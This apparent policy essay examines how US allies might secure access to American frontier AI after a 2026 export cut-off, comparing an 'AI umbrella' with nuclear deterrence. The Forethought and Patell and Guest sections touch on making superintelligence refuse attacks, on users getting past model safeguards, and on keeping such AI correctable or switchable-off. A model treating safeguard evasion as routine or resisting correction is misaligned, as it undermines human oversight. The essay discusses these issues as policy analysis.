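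Belfield compares an allied project with a private one and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranks the allied project first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. It looks even less feasible now than it did in 2024, because the United States does not obviously need allied money. One attraction for Washington was that allies could help pay for frontier models, which might soon cost more than the largest companies would dare to spend. But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that analysts expect five American companies to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI.

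### Data centres and chips in return for access

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests a bargain that doesn't require a joint project. Allied countries would build data centres quickly and offer the capacity to American AI companies. In return, they would ask for parity, meaning that any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale in their countries.

Leicht proposes that allies make these deals with companies rather than the American government. A technology treaty with Washington could collapse in a dispute over something else, such as tariffs. A contract gives a company like Nvidia or Anthropic its own reason to keep the arrangement going. If Washington tried to cut off an ally, companies with large investments there would lobby for an exemption.

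However, a contract cannot permit a company to break export law. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving its foreign customers in June 2026, but it still cut them off. A guarantee of parity with American customers would have mattered only from 26 June, when some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before the allies did. Even then, the allies' contracts would have been with Anthropic, while the Commerce Department made the decision. The American government would therefore keep final control. The contracts would make a cut-off more damaging to it at home, which could make it hesitate or give in sooner.

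Woodward and Rogoyski propose that allies negotiate directly with Washington for published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails, much as countries already do for supplies of energy and weapons. Only the American government can promise not to issue another order like the one in June, so this proposal addresses the gap in Leicht's plan. But it brings back the risk he wanted to avoid, since a new president could drop the promise, so an ally would do best to pursue both plans.

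Either kind of deal has drawbacks. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the United Arab Emirates, which secured an agreement for an enormous AI campus by accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) accepts that some countries may reasonably align with one of the two AI superpowers for protection, but warns that alignment does not guarantee access to the best models.

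The bargain will last only as long as the allies have something the Americans need. Leicht therefore urges them to hold on to whatever will stay scarce when AI is plentiful, including chipmaking equipment, memory chips, factories and laboratories. Even if an AI designs a new drug, someone still has to run the trials and manufacture it. He wants governments to screen foreign purchases of such businesses, since American investors may recognise their value first. He concedes that the United States would have an incentive to build the same capacity at home.

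### Leverage first, then an AI that refuses

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, proposes a two-stage plan to prepare countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea for a more extreme future. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and imagines the United States producing 99 per cent of the world's output.

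In the first stage, they would keep as much economic and military leverage as they could and use it to secure access to frontier models. Access alone might keep them prosperous, because AI creates value only in combination with factories, skilled people and established businesses, most of which are outside the United States. Competition between AI companies might also hold prices down.

Much of this resembles Leicht's bargain, but Forethought adds a threat. It argues that if the United States refused the allies access and China offered it, they should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. It suggests that they might later demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington went back on the deal.

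The threat to side with China is hard to believe when it comes from countries that rely on the United States for protection against China. Japan, for example, would end up depending on the country it most needs protection from instead of on the United States. Forethought acknowledges that the idea is far outside ordinary politics, though it thinks this may change. A kill switch would not require an ally to change sides, but the United States would have to give foreign governments the power to disable its most valuable infrastructure.

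The second stage applies when the allies' leverage is running out. They would insist that the United States build its superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, though the United States could still outgrow them economically. In the hopeful version, Washington gives up an option it has little wish to use, and in return other countries cooperate with it and leave its data centres alone.

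Forethought itself raises the main objections to this plan. The guarantee binds the United States only if it cannot be undone, but the government could retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one, change the law or send the army to destroy the data centres. To rule out all of these, Americans would have to hand military and political power to AI permanently, which Forethought thinks might well strike them as insane. The complete plan would take final control away from the American president without giving it to the allies.

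Checking the guarantee would also be very hard. Inspectors might be able to examine how a company trained one model, but they would still need to know whether any combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it, which Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

Forethought expects any real guarantee to arrive gradually, as AI systems that respect other countries' sovereignty take over more work. For most of that time, the United States could still cancel the guarantee, and nobody would know exactly when it had become permanent. Since the allies lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, Forethought wants them to start now with smaller requests that don't require anyone to hand over power. They could ask to see the rules that govern the AI models the US government uses, and argue that military AI should obey international law.

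### Making restraint believable

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not misuse a lead in AI. They start from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. They think AI may never give anyone such a lead. But a country like China might attack first if it expected the United States to gain one and use it to destroy the Chinese state. The United States would then be safer if it could show that it would not threaten its rivals' survival.

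One way to do this is with costly signals. Some costs apply whatever the United States does later, such as money it spends immediately or commits to paying in future. Others depend on whether it keeps its word. It could make a public promise, which would damage its reputation if broken, or hand over a deposit that it would get back only if it did as it promised.

Suppose, again using invented numbers, that dominating its rivals would be worth 1,000 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. Both want to avoid being attacked while they are still building their lead. If the signal costs 50 whether or not the government later attacks, the aggressive government will pay it, wait until it is strong enough and then dominate its rivals. The payment therefore doesn't show rivals which kind of government they face. A deposit that the government forfeits by attacking works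 better in principle, but it would have to be worth more than 1,000 to stop the aggressive government.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why a lead in AI makes such signals less convincing than usual. The first, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a loss that matters to the United States today may matter little after AI has made it much richer and stronger. If its economy grew tenfold, a deposit worth 5 per cent of national income would shrink to half a per cent. The United States might also care less about foreign opinion if it no longer needed other countries' cooperation.

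The type-shift problem is that intentions change. A president who sincerely promises restraint will leave office, and his successor may feel differently. The same officials may also become more ambitious once domination looks easy. Nobody has ever held so much power, so other countries cannot know how it would affect those officials.

A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems by making domination impossible instead of expensive. The second stage of Forethought's plan is an example. Patell and Guest find several obstacles to it besides the ones that Forethought raises:

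- Developers cannot yet make a model refuse reliably, as the users who get around safeguards keep showing.
- Other countries would have to trust the American systems they knew about and also be sure that there were no secret ones.
- A model that will not design weapons may still make discoveries that people turn into weapons.
- The model would have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits, and if those limits turned out to be badly chosen, nobody could correct them.

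They therefore suggest combining more modest measures. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. Congress could take back more control over decisions to use force and over secret weapons programmes. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them remotely, so that the country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States could also build defensive weapons that fire only in response to an attack.

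Some of this reasoning does not fit allies. A rival can threaten to start a war before the United States gets too far ahead, which gives Washington a strong reason to reassure it. An ally such as Denmark cannot credibly make that threat. Allies also need more from the United States than rivals do. China might be satisfied if the United States left it alone, but a country whose hospitals and banks ran on American models could be ruined if it lost access to them. A little reassurance may be enough to keep a rival from starting a terrible war, but an ally needs to be much surer before it decides to do without its own AI industry.

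The power-shift and type-shift problems do apply to AI. If Washington promises allies access while it needs Dutch machines and Korean memory chips, the promise must still hold once it no longer needs them. The promise must also hold when a new administration takes office, and the Biden administration's list of eighteen favoured countries was dropped after such a change.

Keeping chips abroad might suit allies better than rivals, because under Leicht's bargain American companies would already be using data centres in allied countries. The host government could treat those chips as collateral for its access to AI. But a government that relies on American troops might not dare to seize them, and Patell and Guest acknowledge that an aggressive United States with powerful AI might take them back.

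*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores narrower promises that specially designed chips would enforce. A leading state could, for example, promise not to develop technology that undermined other countries' nuclear deterrents, which would reassure countries under a nuclear umbrella and those with their own weapons. Such a guarantee can cover only technologies that people foresee. By the time an unforeseen one appeared, the countries that had accepted the guarantee might be too far behind to respond.

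*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* rejects the search for guarantees, arguing that a superpower's ally could only hope that its sovereignty would be respected. It proposes that smaller powers jointly prevent every country from building superintelligence, so that they would not have to trust whichever country won the race to build it. But this would require allies to stop both the United States and China, when they could not get an exemption from one export order.

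### Fallbacks and their price

An ally can also limit the damage if a promise fails. A month before the June cut-off, Ward-Jackson and McBride proposed "AI latency", based on Japan's nuclear latency, in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (2026). Europe would keep using the best American models but maintain the ability to build a "good enough" replacement quickly in a crisis.

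Ward-Jackson and McBride propose that a group of willing countries run a permanent programme to adapt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as Singapore already does for South-East Asian languages. The countries would share data and computing power, train engineers, and have their governments practise switching suppliers. They would also agree in advance what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions. Ward-Jackson and McBride offer this as an alternative to making Europe independent in all digital technology. They consider full independence unaffordable and cite an estimate that it would take $300 billion and ten years.

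The allies would control this capacity, but they might not use it in time. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5 to prevent paralysis, although Article 5 lets each member decide what help is necessary. Training also takes time, so an ally that still had to train a replacement in June would have gone without one for months.

Woodward and Rogoyski would have the replacement ready in advance. Organisations would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep the weights of an open model on computers at home. They would regularly test the switch for their most sensitive work. The costs are rough estimates, but a small country could afford them:

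| What the country pays for | Approximate cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at home to run open or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
| Legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |
| Open models adapted to national languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model | Needs that the world market neglects |
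| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use AI well |

A competitive frontier model would cost far more. Leicht estimates about $500 billion over four years for a coalition of allied democracies, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. In *The Moonshot*, he nevertheless calls any claim to sovereignty without competing at the frontier "sovereignty theatre", though he doubts that the allies will compete. They would need about three million advanced Nvidia chips and, at least at first, American AI to help write the code, and Washington could withhold both.

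The cheaper fallback is a weaker model. Woodward and Rogoyski call this kind of fallback "a floor, not parity". In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model. They gave it 41 recently discovered flaws in a widely used program, and it never ran its own code on the target. The best closed models averaged about 20 successes. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. These tests measured attacking ability, but defenders need many of the same skills to find flaws before attackers do.

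The supply of open models is not secure either. China could stop releasing its best ones, and in July there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on using them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store the weights and own enough computers to run them. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips working together.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect many allies to look for alternatives whatever Washington promises. They cite GPS, which the American military could deny to other users in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Replacing a frontier model would be harder, because a model can fall behind in months, while a navigation satellite stays useful for years.

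### Pooling what no ally can afford alone

Brookings assumes that Europe, Japan and South Korea will keep depending on American AI, and proposes "modular sovereignty" to prevent this dependence from becoming subordination, in which they would have to accept priorities set in Washington. The countries would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing power, and each would control how it used the results. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers care who controls the system and will pay more for one they trust.

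Governments would buy from the coalition's suppliers. Public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, 200 times the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". If governments committed to buying a fixed share from these suppliers, the companies could borrow against the orders, much as Airbus benefited from its launch customers.

Members would receive rights in proportion to what they contributed, and major decisions would need a supermajority, so no single country would have the final say. But Brookings estimates that the coalition would cost several hundred billion dollars and that the most likely sources of funding could provide only tens of billions. The coalition would still need American chips. Noetra, the Japanese industrial AI project that Brookings would start from, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

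Brookings disagrees with Forethought about how allies should use their leverage over the chip supply. It opposes threatening to withhold equipment, because this would invite a confrontation, and hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint. American companies already relied on Dutch and Korean suppliers in June 2026, but this did not prevent that month's order. However, the allies had not warned Washington that a cut-off might affect those supplies, so the episode is little evidence of whether a threat would have worked.

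Washington may oppose even a cautious coalition. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group that the EU, Japan and South Korea have joined. The draft said that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Its immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover an allied AI project. Brookings also warns that Washington could put conditions on chip exports or use security relationships to discourage countries from joining such a project. Washington could therefore use its allies' reliance on American nuclear weapons to keep them dependent on American AI.

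## How an AI umbrella would resemble the nuclear one and how it would differ

An ally under an AI umbrella would probably still be under the nuclear one, with the same government controlling both. Much of what the ally has learned about depending on American weapons would apply to depending on American AI.

| Feature | Nuclear umbrella | AI umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The American president | The US government, which can stop American companies from serving foreigners |
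| The ally's voice | Regular talks about plans, but no vote on use | Nothing guaranteed so far; some proposals offer consultation |
| Fear of abandonment | The president may not act when an enemy attacks | The service may stop when the ally needs it most |
| Fear of entrapment | Bases with American bombs become targets | Sites with American data centres could become targets |
| What Washington discourages | A national bomb | Possibly, joint AI projects outside American-led groups |
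| How allies hedge | Japan's nuclear industry, France's own force | Stored open-weight models, national AI companies |

Allies have so far faced much less pressure to forgo a national AI capability than a nuclear one. Nearly all of them have promised by treaty not to build a bomb, but no treaty forbids a European frontier model. The State Department may never send its draft letter about rival initiatives, and Axios reports that the Trump administration has criticised Europe for lacking a strong AI industry. Most allies stay out of the AI race because of the cost.

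The risk of entrapment is easier to overlook. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rival powers will sabotage any AI project that might make one state dominant, through cyberattacks or even physical strikes on data centres. It recommends building data centres far from cities. An ally that hosted American data centres in return for access to AI would therefore risk becoming a target, as Belgium and Germany did when they accepted American nuclear bombs.

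### A service in daily use

A nuclear guarantee is a threat reserved for an emergency that may never come, so if a president withdrew it, German trains would still run the next day. Withdrawing an AI umbrella would disrupt work sooner, because people use AI at work every day and notice within minutes when it stops. When Anthropic shut off its newest models in June 2026, businesses that had built them into their operations stopped in the middle of tasks, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment.

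An AI umbrella would make an ally more dependent than a nuclear one because the protector can withdraw AI in small amounts. A president could hardly suspend a nuclear guarantee briefly to win a tariff dispute, since even a hint that it had lapsed might invite an attack. But Washington could deny one allied ministry access to one model for a month, then restore it when the ally gave way. Such a threat is easier to believe because carrying it out would do the protector little harm.

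Daily use gives the ally evidence that it lacks under the nuclear umbrella. No ally has ever found out whether a president would use nuclear weapons to save it. With AI, the ally can see every day whether the service works, and a short interruption can prompt it to prepare for a longer one. But daily use also makes the supplier harder to leave. Brookings warns that data will build up inside suppliers' systems and workers will learn skills useful on only one platform.

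### Power over the ally itself

Nuclear weapons are of little use for controlling an ally. For example, no US president could plausibly threaten to bomb Copenhagen to get Greenland. Nuclear weapons have not even given the United States much control over its enemies, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and still could not make it stop building its own.

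AI could be much more useful than a nuclear umbrella for controlling an ally. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on work by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states exploit their position at the centre of networks such as bank messaging. Such a state can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or monitor what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. The June order was an example of the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect might arise if an allied trade ministry drafted its negotiating position with a model running in Virginia, where American law can require companies to hand over data.

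The leading state could also use AI to persuade or disrupt. Patell and Guest list expertly designed influence operations and devastating cyberattacks among the things a large lead might allow. Even help with defence could make an ally more vulnerable. A model that finds the flaws in an ally's power grid lets engineers repair them, but anyone who can read the model's reports learns where the grid is weak. The Next Web reports that American agencies have tested Mythos for digital espionage as well as for cyber defence.

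These risks are mostly possibilities, and some would exist without the umbrella. The United States spied on allied leaders long before it had such models, and an ally that refused American AI would still have to worry about American hackers. The umbrella would also expose the information an ally hands over by using the service. An ally can keep that information to itself by running models on its own computers. Otherwise, it becomes more dependent in a way that has no real nuclear equivalent.

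### Companies and substitutes

The US government owns its nuclear weapons, but private companies own the leading AI models, so an ally also has to worry about the companies' decisions. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that the companies could cut off weaker states in disputes over taxes or the regulation of online content. Companies may also do what the government wants without a legal order. Tech Policy Press' *What middle powers risk when AI goes to war* reports that the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request.

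Companies can also give an ally some protection. They earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a reason to resist a cut-off, though this did not prevent the one in June. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons showed that a company may refuse to let its own government use its models for some purposes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a crisis Washington has a 5 per cent chance of stopping every American company from serving an ally, and each company has a 5 per cent chance of stopping for its own reasons. If these risks are independent, an ally with one American supplier has a 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or almost 10 per cent, chance of losing access. Adding a second American supplier only cuts this to about 5 per cent, because a single government order would stop both. If the ally instead adds an open-weight model on its own computers,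 with a 10 per cent chance of failing when needed, the risk of having neither falls to about 1 per cent.

This assumes that the weaker model is good enough. Woodward and Rogoyski think it would be good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting through network logs and deciding which repairs to make first. They also report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, in three years, matching today's best model would take less than a twentieth of the computing power it takes now.

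A second-rate nuclear force is often enough to deter a stronger power, as France's small one may deter Russia, but treaties and American pressure keep most allies from having one. Allies can legally acquire a second-rate AI model fairly cheaply, but it may not stop an attacker who has a better one.

An ally still depends less on Washington for AI than for nuclear protection, because AI has substitutes. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, who expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models after the June order. Building national AI reduces dependence less than its advocates hope. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which about 70 per cent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

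### What the allies supply

During the Cold War, the United States needed West Germany's army and Norway's location, but it could build its bombs without either country. It cannot currently build the best AI systems without its allies, because it relies on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories, European optics, Korean memory and Japanese materials. This makes those allies less dependent, because they can seriously harm the United States in return.

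Washington has some control over this leverage, though. Brookings notes that American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies produce with American technology. The leverage is also very uneven, since the Netherlands has a great deal and Estonia has almost none. Estonia would have to rely on richer allies to bargain on its behalf. Chatham House (2026) finds that more countries are trying to develop their own chokepoints, but building an industry that others cannot replace takes years.

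### Satellite navigation as a test

The Global Positioning System (GPS) resembles an AI umbrella more closely than nuclear weapons do. The US military runs it, people in allied countries use it every day, and Washington can deny it to them. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately limited the civilian signal's accuracy to about 100 metres. Hein, a German engineer who took part in the transatlantic negotiations over satellite navigation, writes in *Inside Galileo* that the United States kept the ability to do so again.

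In March 2002 European transport ministers approved Galileo, a civilian satellite navigation system under European control, although the Pentagon had tried to discourage them. The US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, had written to European defence ministers that Galileo could harm future NATO operations, according to AFP's *US Warns EU About Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001). In the same month as his letter, the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that the EU could become a "vassal" if it neglected space (Agence Europe, 2001).

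Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002) reproduces the European Commission's reply to the Pentagon. The Commission suspected that the Americans mainly wanted to protect their monopoly on secure navigation. It predicted that without Galileo, Europe would lose its autonomy in defence within 20 to 30 years. The technical dispute arose because the Americans wanted to be able to jam Galileo in a war without jamming their own military signal, which would be impossible if both used the same frequencies. In 2004 the two sides agreed to keep the signals apart.

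Europe had other motives for building Galileo besides the fear of losing GPS. Hein recalls that national governments arrived with lists of contracts they wanted for their own industries, and that some of the economic forecasts were greatly exaggerated. Many European armed forces thought they didn't need Galileo's encrypted service, because their alliance with the United States already gave them access to military GPS. SpaceNews reports that defenders of GPS called a complete shutdown inconceivable, yet the Commission kept citing the danger.

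European governments therefore paid for Galileo as a substitute for GPS, even though the United States had never cut them off and had promised not to. This did not break the alliance. An American colleague told Hein that Galileo was the best investment anyone had made in GPS, because competition had led the United States to improve its own system. After the June order, allies have a stronger reason to want a fallback for AI than they had for navigation in 2002.

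Galileo is less encouraging about what allies can achieve. Its first satellites cost about €10 billion, roughly three times the early estimate for deploying the system, and its first services began more than 14 years after the ministers' decision. Europe could tolerate that delay because GPS kept working. An ally that lost access to AI would need a replacement much sooner.

A shared substitute can also create a new dependence. Britain lost access to Galileo's encrypted government signal when it left the EU. It considered building its own satellite navigation system for an estimated £5 billion but dropped the plan in 2020.

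### The same crisis under each umbrella

Suppose that one January, hackers working for Russia cut off electricity to a third of Estonia while Russian troops gather across the border from the city of Narva. The American president is negotiating with Moscow on another matter and wants Estonia to stop calling for new sanctions.

If Estonia had a blackout while Russian troops were at its border, the American nuclear umbrella would not help restore the power, since nobody would use a nuclear weapon over a blackout. It might keep the troops on their own side of the border, because Moscow could not be sure that an invasion would stay conventional. If the American president privately told Estonia to keep quiet or look after itself, nothing in the country would stop working. The risk of invasion would rise if Moscow found out, but Estonia would still have time to ask Britain, France and its neighbours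 for more troops. If Russia invaded and nobody helped, Estonia could lose its independence.

Under the AI umbrella, an American model helps Estonia by finding the software flaw the hackers used and drafting a repair within hours, long before anyone has to decide about going to war. But on Friday evening the US president has the Commerce Department suspend the service. The hackers still have their own tools. By Saturday Estonian engineers are using an open-weight model stored in Tallinn, which misses some flaws, and two hospitals are running on generators. The Estonian government can get the service back by dropping its call for sanctions. If it refuses, people suffer, but the engineers eventually restore the power.

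The AI umbrella is more useful to Estonia in this crisis, but it also exposes Estonia to more pressure. Losing nuclear protection would be worse, but it would harm Estonia only if Russia invaded, whereas losing AI would hurt that weekend. The president is therefore more likely to get what he wants by threatening to withdraw the AI. Estonia could not easily respond by ending the AI arrangement, because it would still need the same president's protection against the troops near Narva.

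### If the leader no longer needed its allies

Russia and China's ability to retaliate and the benefits of having allies have limited what the United States could do with its nuclear weapons. ChinaTalk's *Will everyone get nukes* stresses that Washington extended its deterrent to keep Western Europe and East Asia open to American trade, not out of charity. A decisive strategic advantage in AI could remove both limits.

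Those who think such an advantage is possible expect AI to speed up all military research. Hendrycks and colleagues describe sensors that could reveal submarines anywhere in the ocean, systems that could find every mobile missile launcher, and defences that could stop any remaining missiles. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear weapons. A rival might not adapt in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites America's newest missile submarine, which shipyards began building in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031.

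*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula that can be used to work out how better weapons affect deterrence. A state that attacks a nuclear rival gains *V* if it destroys all the rival's weapons, which has probability *π*, and loses *D* to retaliation if it does not. Leaving aside a fixed cost, the attack is worthwhile only if *πV* is greater than (1 − *π*)*D*. If *D* is 1,000 and *π* is 10 per cent, the gain has to be more than 9,000. If AI raises *π* to 95 per cent, a gain of about 53 is enough.

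But nobody could know that *π* was 95 per cent rather than 50, and at 50 per cent the gain would have to exceed 1,000. Fearon argues that an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and the attacker could not rehearse them realistically. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made the same point in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The interviewer, Rodriguez, reports in her summary that they think even a 95 per cent effective first strike would be an enormous gamble.

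The rival could also adapt by using more decoys or delivering its bombs by other means, including underwater drones and smuggling. According to an analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI will probably help those who hide weapons as well as those who look for them. Patell and Guest add that the attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept.

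These objections are stronger for submarines and missiles than for computer networks. Fearon's argument relies partly on rivals keeping their nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, and he wrote it seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Rodriguez's summary describes a cyberattack on the links between leaders and their weapons as perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. But Fearon points out that the effect would be temporary unless the attacker then destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government. A lasting advantage over Russia or China therefore looks unlikely while both keep adapting their forces, though nobody can rule it out.

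Fearon's argument is less reassuring for most allies, because it applies mainly to countries with their own nuclear weapons. He expects AI to make conventional forces more effective against countries that have no nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues call this advantage "subnuclear dominance", the ability to subdue other states without upsetting nuclear deterrence. A lead that left China secure could therefore still give Washington much more power over Japan or Germany. France would be better protected, as would Britain for as long as its missiles remained usable.

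The United States could also stop needing its allies without any military breakthrough. *Decisive Economic Advantage* reports 4,000 simulations of competition in AI. In 40 to 60 per cent of them, the leader's income grew to a hundred times its rival's and the gap was still widening. These shares depend on the assumptions used and are not probabilities, but allied markets might matter much less to a leader that far ahead. An ally might not notice the change until it was too late to use its leverage. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles, but the Modern War Institute expects no equivalent signal when someone first builds superintelligence.

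A decisive advantage in AI would make an American promise to protect allies easier to believe than at any time since the early 1950s, because a president who no longer feared retaliation could defend Tallinn without risking New York. But that president would also need Estonia less, and Estonia would have no protection if he turned against it.
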